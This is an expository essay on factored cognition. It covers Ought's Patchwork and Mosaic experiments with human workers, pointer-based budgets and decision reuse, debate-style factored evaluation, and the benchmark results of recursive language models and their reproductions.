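When a program reuses a person's decision, it also repeats any mistake in it. People do not always make the same choice in the same situation, so a second worker might have avoided the mistake. Language models can also give different outputs for the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this variation in hosted models, which occurs even at the setting meant to remove randomness, to rounding effects and the way providers group requests. A local model with a fixed seed repeated itself exactly. Replaying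 a recorded decision hides this variation and keeps whichever version came first.

A recorded answer can also go out of date. A question about yesterday's sensor readings needs a new answer every day, though its wording never changes. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) identifies this problem in caches that match questions by similarity when the correct output depends on outside data. Ought's immutable messages avoid it as long as the workers consult nothing outside the tree.

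Reuse for language-model agents often works in the opposite order from Ought's, with the model seeing all the particulars and software removing them afterwards. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) took the plan from a completed task, stripped out names and numbers, and stored the rest as a template under a keyword such as "mean calculation". When a task with the same keyword came up, a small model filled in the template, so the large model did not have to plan again. Across five sets of tasks, using the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, costs fell by 50 per cent and running time by 27 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent of what the large model achieved alone. On questions about company finances, accuracy was 85.5 per cent with templates but only 72 per cent with complete records of earlier runs, because the small model handled the long logs poorly.

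Such a template lacks the guarantee of a locked pointer, because the planner saw the particulars and the plan may still depend on them after the names are stripped out. Matching can also go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues reused answers for questions that merely sounded alike, false matches substantially reduced accuracy. Ought (2018) warned in its talk that even a low rate of false matches could cascade, because each inappropriate action sets up the next one. Ought also pointed out that automating 90 per cent of the actions is not enough when a tree grows exponentially. Whole subtrees have to run without people, as they did in Affable.

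For tasks that recur on a schedule, *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records the tool calls of a single run, replaces the changeable parts with variables, and repeats the run without calling a model. The paper reports that this cuts token use by 99 per cent.

### Answers that fail

Lazy expansion can hide a failure until someone opens the result. A subquestion that never gets an answer does no harm to a worker who never unlocks it, just as an endless computation did no harm in Henderson and Morris's lists. A reply that contains no answer causes more trouble. Suppose a worker asks how many letters Nora hid, receives the locked pointer $a1, and immediately asks "What is 7 * $a1?" The first helper runs out of budget and replies with an apology. Because nobody has opened $a1, the second question still goes ahead, and the next worker unlocks the pointer to find, in Ought's example,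 "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

A worker who waited for each answer would have noticed the problem in time, but would have worked more slowly. Ought's README says that Patchwork needs some way to mark an answer as failed, and suggests giving every subquestion two possible successor contexts, one for success and one for failure. The program would create the more likely one. If that turned out to be wrong, it would go back, create the other, and discard any work that depended on the mistake.

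AsyncFC handles failed tool calls by tracking which calls use which futures, so it can cancel everything that depends on a failed call and leave the rest running. The model then gets a message that separates the failed call from the calls cancelled because of it. In the example, the multiplication by seven would never start, and the worker would learn that the count of the letters had failed.

### Guessing a value and redoing the work

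Ought's two-successor idea is a form of speculative execution, in which a computer starts on work before it knows whether the work is needed. Processors do this when they guess which way a program will branch. Ought also proposed guessing the text itself. If answers to some question usually take the form "The answer is #1", the program could assume that form and let the next worker begin. It could also guess what a locked pointer contains, continue from there, and redo the later steps if the guess was wrong.

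Whether guessing ahead is worthwhile depends on how often the guesses are right. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a small model guess what a language-model agent's environment would return, so that the agent could start its next step from the guess. If the environment takes *E* seconds, the guess *G* seconds and the agent's next step *A* seconds, a correct guess saves the smaller of *A* and *E* − *G*. With *E* = 10, *G* = 1 and *A* = 4, it saves 4 seconds.

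In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, 16.3 per cent of the guesses matched exactly. When the small model could draw on records of earlier tasks and its own earlier mistakes, the rate rose to 40 per cent, which would save an average of 1.6 seconds per step in the example above. On the five other benchmarks, the best rates were between 17 and 34 per cent. Most guesses were still wrong, but a wrong guess uses extra tokens without adding delay, since the agent would have been waiting anyway.

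Li and colleagues start only work that has no side effects, such as model calls or read-only queries, because an email sent on a wrong guess can't be taken back. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this restriction for coding agents. The system guesses the agent's next tool call, runs it in a private copy of the files, and records which version of each file the call read. When the agent reaches that point, the system releases the result if the agent requests the same call and those files haven't changed. If the agent has edited one of them in the meantime, the system discards the copy and runs the call again.

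TomasuLLM copies an existing file at once and checks later whether the copy is still current. When a result does not exist yet, the system has to wait for it, as when a test needs a server to restart with new code. The system also never runs an edit it has only guessed, because it would have to invent the text. With these rules, agents worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks, and an audit of 4,010 checks found no case in which the system released a result it should have discarded.

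The people in a Patchwork tree would have to do the discarded work by hand, and Ought planned speculative execution only for later versions.

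## Budgets and reading limits: the Mosaic experiments with people

With lazy expansion, workers decide what to open and what to ask, and only a budget limits the total. Christiano's meta-execution counts this budget in operations, and opening a pointer or sending a question uses one operation. The first worker might start with a billion. A worker who sends a question gives the recipient part of their budget, and the recipient returns whatever is left with the reply. A worker who runs out must reply immediately, but the reply can be an error message that explains the overrun and asks for a larger budget.

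### Paying for a multiplication

Suppose Ada has a budget of 100 operations when she asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", and she gives Ben 40 of them. He takes the same steps as before, and each helper opens only the numbers they need.

| Ben's step | Cost to Ben | Sent with the question | Returned unused | Ben's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the question | | | | 40 |
| Asks Carla whether #1 is 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 38 |
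| Opens #2 | 1 | | | 37 |
| Asks Dev for the first product | 1 | 10 | 8 | 34 |
| Asks Emma for the second product | 1 | 10 | 8 | 31 |
| Asks Farid for the sum | 1 | 10 | 8 | 28 |

Ben returns the 28 with his reply. Ada then has 87, and 86 after she opens the product. Ben's multiplication took 12 operations, five by him and seven by his helpers.

Ben had to choose those amounts without knowing whether #1 was 300 or a nested structure with a million digits. He sent Dev ten operations. If he had sent one, Dev could have opened only one factor and would have had to apologise for not finishing. Anyone who passes on an unopened pointer has this problem, because the pointer looks the same whatever it refers to.

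One solution is to start with a small budget and increase it if necessary. In its README for Patchwork, Ought treats asking the same question again with a larger budget as an important special case. The new question can include a pointer to the workspaces from the first attempt, so the second group of workers can reuse the first group's findings. For workspaces that stay open after producing an answer, Ought suggests in the taxonomy giving each subquestion a small share of the budget at first. Increasing that share later would mark the subquestion's workspace as due for more work.

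An operation is also a crude unit. Opening a pointer counts as one operation whether the message behind it is a digit or a full paragraph, and the number of operations a task takes depends heavily on how the data is stored. Reaching the last sentence of a long book takes thousands of operations in a linked list and only a handful in a tree. Large budgets also shrink quickly as workers delegate. If a worker splits a billion operations evenly among ten helpers, and each helper does the same with its share, the workers about nine levels below the top have one operation each.

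People who run language-model agents now need something similar. Microsoft notes that an agent's run is a branching set of calls, including calls by subagents, while ordinary cost controls treat each request in isolation. It describes attaching one run ID to every call and counting them all against a single budget. Nobody then has to guess what each helper will need, but one runaway helper can use up the whole budget. Under Christiano's rule, that helper could waste only the share that came with its question.

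### Why a visible budget defeats decision reuse

Patchwork had no budgets. Ought noted in the README that adding them would have greatly reduced decision reuse, because a balance on the screen makes otherwise identical contexts differ.

Without budgets, answering "What is the length of list #1?" for a list of a thousand items took six human decisions, which the program could repeat for the other 4,996. If each screen also shows a balance, no two workspaces look alike when they open, because each starts with less than the one above it. In each of the thousand workspaces with a non-empty list, a person then has to decide afresh to ask whether the list is empty, to ask for the remainder, and to ask for the remainder's length. Those steps take 3,000 decisions, not counting any needed for the adding.

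The README proposes three fixes. The simplest, which Christiano used in some of his programs, is to show the budget rounded to the nearest power of ten. Balances between one and a million then appear as at most seven different numbers, so people would make the six decisions at most seven times each, however long the list. But a worker who sees 1,000 may actually have 600 or 3,000, and could promise helpers more than the remaining budget.

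The second fix hides the budget behind a pointer, #b. Workers who don't need the budget never open it, so their decisions apply to any amount. A worker who does need it can ask "What is the nearest power of 10 for budget #b", and only the helper who answers sees the exact figure.

The third is to stop requiring identical contexts and let a trained predictor judge which ones are similar enough for the same decision. A small difference in budget would then rarely matter. But the predictor can be wrong about which differences are small, and this approach loses the guarantee that locked pointers provided.

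### Mosaic

Ought ran group experiments with Mosaic, a web app that Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built. In mid-2018, Ought described an early version that could hold trees of questions with pointers but could not distribute work among several users. Nobody had tested it beyond informal trials with one person at a time. Ought planned to have a human manager hand out tasks to about five people. This would have been an easy way to see how much harder a problem is for isolated workers than for one person doing the entire breakdown alone.

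Managing the work by hand was harder than Ought had expected, so the developer Zak Miller rebuilt much of the app over the following months. Ought listed the changes in a progress update in December 2018. Mosaic now turned any text in square brackets into a pointer automatically. A scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the main questions, and held back each workspace until its subquestions were finished. People could still leave an answer unread, but they could no longer carry on before it existed, as Patchwork had allowed with locked answers.

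Mosaic limited both the time people could spend and the number of characters that could enter and leave a workspace. A person used up their time budget by working in a workspace and could share it with subquestions, much as Ada shared her operations with Ben. Time is a fairer measure of reading than operations, because a long paragraph takes longer to read than a digit.

Ought also added oracles, participants with an unlimited budget and all the background information who answer subquestions directly. An oracle answers the subquestions that everyone agrees a group could work out, such as what a word in line 12 refers to, so the others can spend their time on subquestions whose outcome is in doubt. The drawback is that a tree with oracles shows only that limited workers could do the whole job if the skipped parts are as easy as assumed.

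Mosaic didn't repeat recorded decisions. Ought had planned to delay most experiments until it had an app that could repeat them, but later decided to collect evidence from people while it worked separately on the more ambitious software.

### Seven sessions of reading questions

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI risk) and similar organisations. Together, participants spent about 50 hours in the sessions, including some time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions, the group worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In all but the last session, participants had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

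Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the group split them up, so in one-hour sessions the participants finished only a few. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, splitting the work made it take at least twelve times as long. It is unclear whether Ought counted elapsed time or person-hours. If it counted elapsed time, the increase in labour was larger still, since several people were working at once.

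Ought attributed the delay to the overhead of splitting the work. Someone who arrives in a workspace has to read the question and notes, work out what the previous person was trying to do, and choose a next step before typing anything. A person working alone does this once, but when an hour of work is split into 90-second shifts, it has to be done forty times.

Participants also lacked shared habits. For example, they disagreed on whether a worker should use all of its time or return the remainder when more work was unlikely to help. Under the budget rules, unused time goes back, but the rules can't determine when a worker should stop. Participants kept a document of proposed norms, but by December they did not yet consistently agree on or follow them.

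Ought concluded that splitting up thinking seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the group could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions had not reached the really hard part of the problem. It called the experiments exploratory, meaning that their purpose was to improve the method. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, wrote in a comment the following spring that the aim so far had been to get feedback on the setup and "not to gather object-level data", and that the setup had changed a lot from week to week. Seven sessions, each different from the last, with participants who mostly knew the theory behind them, are enough to find out that an app is awkward but provide little evidence about how well the average group could do.

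### Limiting what people read instead of how long they take

The 90-second limit forced people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought thought this might be making the problems harder than necessary. By December, Ought was more optimistic about limiting bandwidth, for example by letting each workspace read and write at most 400 characters.

The time limit and the character limit restrict different things. Ninety seconds has to cover reading, thinking and typing, so a participant who fails to find a good subquestion may have a problem that can't be split, or may just type slowly. A limit of 400 characters, about 70 words, lets people think for as long as they like about very little text, so failures are more likely to come from difficulty splitting the problem. The character limit can also be stricter, because a person who did nothing but read for 90 seconds could get through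 around 350 words.

The drawback is that a worker with unlimited time can build up the unwritten understanding that Ought's 15-minute limit was meant to prevent, although a worker with only 400 characters in view has little to build it from.

A reading limit also suits pointers better than a limit on the number of operations, because all the text a pointer opens counts against the limit. A worker with a 400-character limit who opens a 300-character paragraph has 100 characters left for everything else, so workers don't need to be told to leave the rest of the book closed.

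In early internal experiments, Ought asked participants to restrain themselves by not using all the available time and not expanding too many pointers. It dropped these rules to make taking part simpler and switched to what it called "no holds barred", in which participants could do anything that Mosaic allowed. A rule against expanding "too many" pointers is hard to follow and harder to check. If one person stops at two pointers and another expands nine and gets a better answer, nobody knows whether the group has found a good method or broken the rules. Restraint would also have brought little benefit, because Mosaic did not reuse decisions.

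### Judges who could not open the text

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers, which it called factored generation, to asking them to judge answers, which it called factored evaluation. For example, a group that might have listed the nouns in a sentence now had to decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a question about the nouns.

Some of the reasons came from the 2018 sessions. Trees for any interesting task had been enormous. Oracles could replace the less interesting branches, but somebody had to choose which those were. If an opponent makes that choice, and wins by finding a place where the splitting fails, the experiment is already a contest over whether an answer holds up. Ought also argued that checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku, and that there is no point in rebuilding from small steps an ability that experts already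 have. The last reason was that, for training, a tree that compares two answers measures how bad a model's poor copy is, while a tree that generates answers only gives the model examples to copy.

In the new experiments, a judge faced a question such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. Each of those questions also received two competing answers, and another judge chose between them in the same way. The process ended when judges chose without asking more questions.

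The experts could say what they liked, but they could not lie about a quotation or its position in the text. The rest of the setup depended on this rule. In his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller gave an example based on the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The experts disagree about whether the plan could have worked. One says the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound reasonable to someone who hasn't read the article.

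The judge asks for the best argument against one of the answers and is told that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that a pykrete boat is possible. Another judge, who has to decide how strong this argument is, asks whether the presenters doubted the idea would work at full scale. The experts quote one passage in which the presenters find that pykrete is bulletproof, and another in which they build a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. A judge who knows nothing else about the subject can see which quotation answers the question, and the result goes back up the tree.

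Quotations partly replaced pointers, since both connect a worker to the exact wording of a text that the worker can't read in full. But a worker who holds #1 can open any part of it, including parts nobody has recommended. The judge, however, saw only the passages of the review or article that two experts chose to quote, and one of those experts was trying to deceive the judge. The other expert could protect the judge by answering a misleading quotation with a better one.

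At the time of the talk, the honest experts were not rewarded for winning, and Ought relied on them to do the right thing. Stuhlmüller said Ought had taken about six months to arrive at this setup. By October 2019, more than 60 people were together working over 150 hours a week.

Judging did not keep the trees small. A judge who asks six questions creates six more judgments, each of which can create six more, so a tree can have 258 subquestions within three levels of the first question. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one tree for more than two months, over 195 assignments, without answering the main question. By then the tree had 42 subquestions.

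Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and argue only about that path, each conceding the other's answers everywhere else. The work then grows with the depth of the tree instead of multiplying at each level. The outcome also depends on whether the honest expert can spot the branch where the other side's case is weakest.

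In October 2019 Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on reading questions. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win, but participants mostly found tricks specific to the rules and the music reviews. Even skilled participants misread things, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. It also decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them first on single-layer trees.

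### One step of an argument at a time

That plan led to the last of these experiments, the only one to report accuracy scores. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against, and said how likely it was to be true. The argument failed if the judges thought any step was weak.

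Ought analysed 49 arguments with 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The table shows how judges did with quotations alone and with both quotations and subclaims.

| What supported the main claim | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

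These figures are biased upward because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Accuracy fell to 59 and 55 per cent with two other settings it tried for the version with subclaims. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought said its results did not show whether the extra layer made a significant difference.

One false claim that judges accepted said that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations in its favour called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The review makes clear in several places that they are older, and one is a college graduate, but no quotation of 200 characters could show this. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000. Judges accepted nine false claims under one setting, and Ought attributed eight of these mistakes to judges not noticing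 that key evidence was missing. Nora's readers had the same trouble. A pointer to the sentences around each quotation might have helped where 300 characters would have been enough, though not within a 200-character limit.

### The comparison nobody ran

None of these experiments isolated the effect of pointers. In the 2018 sessions all the participants had pointers, and Ought could compare the groups only with a person reading the whole passage alone, which differs from the group setup in nearly every respect. The 2019 judges could not open the text at all. The film-review experiment varied the number of layers in an argument, and Ought noted that some judges of the deeper arguments also saw more text than the others.

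An experiment on pointers would give two groups the same questions, total time and character limit, but let only one group put bracketed text into its messages. The texts would need to be long enough for the difference to matter. People can pass along an SAT passage of several hundred words in 400-character pieces, though it's a nuisance, but they can't do this with a novel. Without such an experiment, the case for pointers in groups of people rests on the bandwidth argument and on worked examples like Ben's multiplication.

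No later experiment with people filled the gap. Evans (2020) announced the film-review results on a discussion forum, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety there, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought had moved on to language models. It built Elicit, a research assistant that splits a scientific question into steps such as finding relevant papers and answering the question from a single abstract. Stuhlmüller called it the natural continuation of the work with people, now that models could do the steps.

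## Keeping the text in a program variable: recursive language models

The people in Ought's experiments could find out what was behind a pointer only by reading it or asking someone else to. A language model can also write a program to search, measure or split a text that no model has read. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. The system wraps an ordinary language model, accepts a prompt of any length and returns an answer, so to its user it looks like a model without a context limit.

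### The loop

The system opens a Python session, known as a REPL (read-eval-print loop), which runs one piece of code at a time and keeps its variables in between. It then works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole prompt in the session as a variable called `context`. It also adds a function, `llm_query`, that sends text to another model and returns the reply.
2. It gives the main model, called the root, a short description of the variable, such as its length, its first few characters and how to get at parts of it.
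3. The root writes some code, and the session runs it.
4. The system adds the code to the root's history, along with a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable called `Final`. The system returns the value of that variable as the answer.

The variable's name serves the same purpose as #1. It is a handle, meaning a reference that a program accepts, and the root can use it without having the text in its context.

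The shortening in step 4 stops the root from printing the whole novel into its own window. If each turn adds *c* tokens to the history and the window holds *K*, the root has at most *K*/*c* turns. At 2,000 tokens a turn, GPT-5's 272,000-token window allows 136. But a single turn can run a loop that calls other models thousands of times, so the limit on turns hardly limits the total work.

At recursion depth 0, the root has no `llm_query`, only the variable and its own code. At depth 1, the code can call plain models, which read what they receive and reply. At depth 2, the code can start a complete second system with its own session and variable, and that system's code can call plain models.

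### Counting the questions about places

Suppose the prompt contains 6,000 lines, each with a user's number and a question from that user, and the task is to count the questions that ask for a place. A keyword search won't work, because "What is the capital of Peru?" asks for a place without using the word "where", and "Where does the phrase 'red tape' come from?" uses the word but probably doesn't ask for a place.

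In its first turn the root prints the first 200 characters and sees how the lines look. In its second it writes something like this:

```
lines  = split context into lines
labels = empty list
for each batch of 100 lines:
    reply  = llm_query("Label each question PLACE or OTHER." + batch)
    labels = labels + (reply split into lines)
Final = number of PLACE in labels
```

The loop makes 60 model calls, and each call receives only its own 100 lines. The root has read about three lines in total. Python does the addition, which models do less reliably. The root could write the same code for a prompt of 600,000 lines.

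The code can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If one model returns 99 labels for its 100 lines, the total may be off by one, but the root receives only a plausible number. The root can catch this by comparing the number of labels with the number of lines and repeating any batch that doesn't match, but it has to include that check itself.

Suppose the task is instead to list every pair of users who both asked about a place. Once the labels are in a variable, the code can build the list without another model call. If 500 users qualify, the list has 124,750 pairs, and no model has to output them because the code puts the list in `Final`.

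### Three flaws in a similar design

Zhang and colleagues set this loop, their Algorithm 1, beside an Algorithm 2 that looks much the same. It too can run code, search and call other models, but it has three flaws:

- It puts the prompt into the model's context window, so a long text either doesn't fit or has to be summarised.
- The model types the final answer itself, so the answer can't be longer than the model can write.
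- Calling another model is an action that the model writes out each time, and code can't do it. To count the questions about places, the model would have to type 60 requests with 100 lines in each.

Christiano's pointers had already fixed the first two flaws, since both questions and answers could contain pointers. But people using Mosaic still typed every subquestion, so the third flaw remained. Ought dealt with the repetition by replaying a worker's recorded decisions, while a recursive language model writes a loop that issues the subquestions.

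### A variable compared with a locked pointer

A worker in Patchwork can't learn anything from a locked pointer until somebody opens it, but code can do a lot with a variable that no model has read. Workers that could each read one page had to open all 400 pages of a novel to establish that it had no dog in it. Code can search the novel for "dog" in a fraction of a second. An empty result shows that the word doesn't appear, but the novel could still mention a spaniel. To rule out every dog, a model still has to read the pages, or the root model has to think of every breed to search for.

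The root can also use code to decide where to split the text. It can inspect a sample of a contract, find that the clauses are numbered, and give each model one clause along with the definitions from page 3. Ought's messages, by contrast, come in pieces that somebody chose beforehand.

Ought could reuse a worker's decisions because a worker who hasn't opened #1 makes a choice that applies to any content. Keeping the text in a variable doesn't guarantee this. The root model sees the text's length and opening characters, so two prompts rarely look identical to it, and its code may depend on what it saw. The code may also branch on words that no model ever sees. For example, an instruction such as "if the page contains 'letters', ask a model about it" skips a page that mentions only "the envelopes".

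The lowest-level calls do not always receive a reference. When the code calls `llm_query`, it pastes the batch into the other model's prompt, passing the text by value. At depth 2, the slice goes into a new variable, so the next system receives a reference again.

### What GPT-5 scored

In a revised version of the paper from 2026, Zhang and colleagues report results for recursion depths from 0 to 3. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, was the root, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. There were four tasks:

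- **Code:** multiple-choice questions about software repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- **Search:** 150 questions that each need evidence from several documents in a set of 1,000, which comes to between 6 and 11 million tokens.
- **Counting:** 50 questions from a benchmark called OOLONG, much like the one about places, over 131,000 tokens. Nearly every line matters.
- **Pairs:** 20 questions about pairs of lines, over 32,000 tokens. The score, F1, penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones.

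Only the first two involve texts too long for GPT-5's window. The table gives the score out of 100, then the average cost per question and its standard deviation, both in dollars.

| Setup | Code | Search | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 (0.13 ± 0.07) | 0.0 | 44.0 (0.14 ± 0.02) | 0.1 (0.16 ± 0.10) |
| Compaction | 58.0 (1.31 ± 1.46) | 70.5 (0.57 ± 0.10) | 46.0 (0.13 ± 0.01) | 0.1 (0.13 ± 0.09) |
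| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Variable, depth 0 | 58.0 (0.18 ± 0.56) | 88.0 (0.44 ± 0.90) | 36.0 (0.37 ± 0.42) | 43.9 (0.69 ± 1.16) |
| Variable, depth 1 | 62.0 (0.11 ± 0.10) | 91.3 (0.99 ± 1.22) | 56.0 (0.43 ± 0.85) | 58.0 (0.33 ± 0.20) |
| Variable, depth 2 | 66.0 (0.15 ± 0.30) | 92.0 (0.55 ± 0.69) | 56.5 (1.10 ± 3.25) | 65.5 (0.33 ± 0.44) |
| Variable, depth 3 | 58.0 (0.15 ± 0.27) | 92.0 (0.51 ± 0.54) | 58.0 (0.51 ± 0.54) | 76.0 (0.39 ± 0.32) |

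The coding agent is OpenCode, an open-source program in which a model edits files and runs commands. Zhang and colleagues give no costs for it.

The standard deviation of the cost is often larger than the average. On the counting task at depth 2, a question cost $1.10 on average with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times more than the rest. Across all the tasks, the median run at depth 1 was cheaper than the median run with the text in the prompt, but the average was higher because the system sometimes runs for a long time without finding an answer. Searching 1,000 documents cost $0.99 at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all of them would cost between $1.50 and $2.75, so the system evidently left much of the text unread.

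### What the reference does and what recursion adds

On the search task, most of the gain comes from taking the text out of the prompt. OpenCode scored 0 when it received the documents in its prompt and 94.0 when it received them as a file. The same change raised the score of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0 to 84.0 with Opus 4.1. A recursive language model with the text in a variable scored 88.0 even at depth 0, where the root can't call other models. On code questions, moving the text from the prompt to a file raised OpenCode's score from 18.0 to 64.0.

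On the counting task, the text fits in GPT-5's window, and moving it to a variable without allowing model calls lowered the score from 44.0 to 36.0. Without those calls, the code had to sort questions by keyword. Allowing them raised the score to 56.0, so recursion added 20 points on this task.

The most striking comparison is on the pairs task, where the coding agent with a file scored 4.8 and the variable at depth 1 scored 58.0. The variable at depth 0 scored 43.9, also without calling any models, so recursion can't explain about 39 of the 53 points. One possible explanation is that the answer is a list, which the recursive system can return from a variable but the coding agent has to type out. Another is that the recursive system's instructions contain worked examples of code for cutting up a text. Zhang and colleagues found that on the counting task such examples greatly improved both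 the score and the root's first attempt at splitting the work, even when they had nothing to do with the question. They did not test these explanations separately on pairs. Recursion accounts for the rise from 43.9 to 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3, measured on 20 questions.

Compaction did fairly well on the two tasks with very long texts. It scored 58.0 on code, close to the 62.0 reached by keeping the text in a variable, but cost twelve times as much. On search it was about 21 points behind but cheaper, because a much cheaper model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries. On the other two tasks the text fits in the window, so there was probably little to compact, and the scores were nearly the same as with the text in the prompt.

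Going beyond depth 1 made little difference to GPT-5's scores, except on the pairs task. Its code scores of 62, 66 and 58 would correspond to 31, 33 and 29 right answers out of 50. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the extra depth lowered scores on three of the four tasks. Its counting score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, although its search score rose from 44.7 to 68.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the falls to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that doesn't run, and more layers create more opportunities for such errors.

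### Other groups' results

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, repeated three of the four tasks and found less benefit from recursion than the original paper did. With GPT-5, the version without model calls did better on code (65.2 against 59.5) and search (89.7 against 86.0), and only slightly worse on counting (50.5 against 53.0). The original paper reported 36.0 for counting without calls, so recursion's apparent advantage on that task fell from 20 points to 2.5. With Qwen3-Coder, recursion helped on all three tasks, by 1 to 7 points. On texts that fit comfortably in the model's window, recursive systems often did worse than the plain model.

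They did not run the pairs task, where recursion had helped GPT-5 at every depth. They also proposed an alternative to recursion. The system writes eight programs independently, keeps those that reach the most common answer, and picks one based on the model's stated confidence and the brevity of its reasoning. GPT-5 scored 74.1 on code and 94.6 on search this way, without any calls to other models. The eight attempts run in parallel, so they take little extra time, but each one adds to the cost.

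Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, got even less favorable results in another reproduction. It tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on the counting task with texts of at most 65,536 tokens and on a simple search for one hidden phrase.

| Setup | Hidden phrase, DeepSeek | Hidden phrase, Kimi | Counting, DeepSeek | Counting, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
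| Depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

With DeepSeek, the hidden-phrase task took 3.6 seconds with the text in the prompt, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, when asked which "magic numbers" the text mentioned, the system replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which the model knew from its training. In another run, Kimi K2 returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer.

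These results come from a single run of 20 questions per cell, and the one large gain is doubtful. In notes on the experiment, Wang attributes DeepSeek's zero on the counting task to the format of its answers. The model had found the answers but wrapped them in long explanations that the scoring rejected. The rise from 0 to 42.1 may therefore have little to do with reading. The losses on texts that fit in the window agree with what Alizadeh and colleagues found.

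In theory, depth should matter a great deal. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a system with a fixed number of levels can solve no more than a single model that keeps summarising its own context. When the depth can grow with the problem, the system can solve problems that need exponential time, the same class that Hubinger reached for trees of plain-text questions. But such proofs assume that workers carry out each step correctly, and Qwen3-Coder's syntax errors show that real workers don't always do so.

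### Taking the loop away from the model

Some critics accept keeping the text in a variable but object to letting the model write the control code. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that a free-form loop has no guaranteed end and no predictable cost. Its system keeps the prompt in a variable but replaces the root model's programs with a planner that combines a small library of tested operations, such as split, map, filter and reduce. Models work only on pieces small enough to read. For a text of 128,000 tokens, with pieces of up to 8,000 tokens and four-way splits, two rounds of splitting produce 16 pieces, which take 16 calls to read. The number of calls can be calculated before the system starts.

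Across nine models and four tasks, this system beat the free-form version in 29 of 36 comparisons and ran up to 4.1 times as fast on average. The gains were largest for weaker models, which is consistent with the syntax-error explanation. The system is less flexible, however, because the planner can't invent a method that the library lacks.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) make a similar case in *LCM*, written for Voltropy, the company that develops the coding agent Volt. They object that the free-form design makes a model write its own error handling every time and puts even short questions through machinery they don't need. In Volt, the model makes one tool call that names a file of items, an instruction and the required form of the replies. The software then processes the items 16 at a time, checks the form of each reply and retries any that fail. Each item gets its own call, so a model can't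 lose a line as it might when given 100 at once.

Volt also has a rule against workers passing on the whole job unread, like the helpers who keep asking each other to "Summarize the book #1". A subagent that wants to start another must state what it is handing over and what it will do itself, and the software rejects the request if the subagent keeps nothing. A subagent could get round this by keeping some trivial piece, though Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests. Volt scored higher than Claude Code on the counting benchmark at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens when both used Opus 4.6.

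The opposite remedy is to give the called models more freedom. The original system calls a bare model at depth 1. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and colleagues (2026) instead had the main model write a script that starts full subagents, each able to read files and run code. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.4 on 199 counting questions. Another group had measured GPT-5 at 59.2 with the text in the prompt, a recursive language model at 64.4, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at 71.8 with the text in files. Codex beat the recursive language model in that comparison, whereas OpenCode had trailed it slightly in the original paper. Lumer and colleagues did not measure what their subagents cost.

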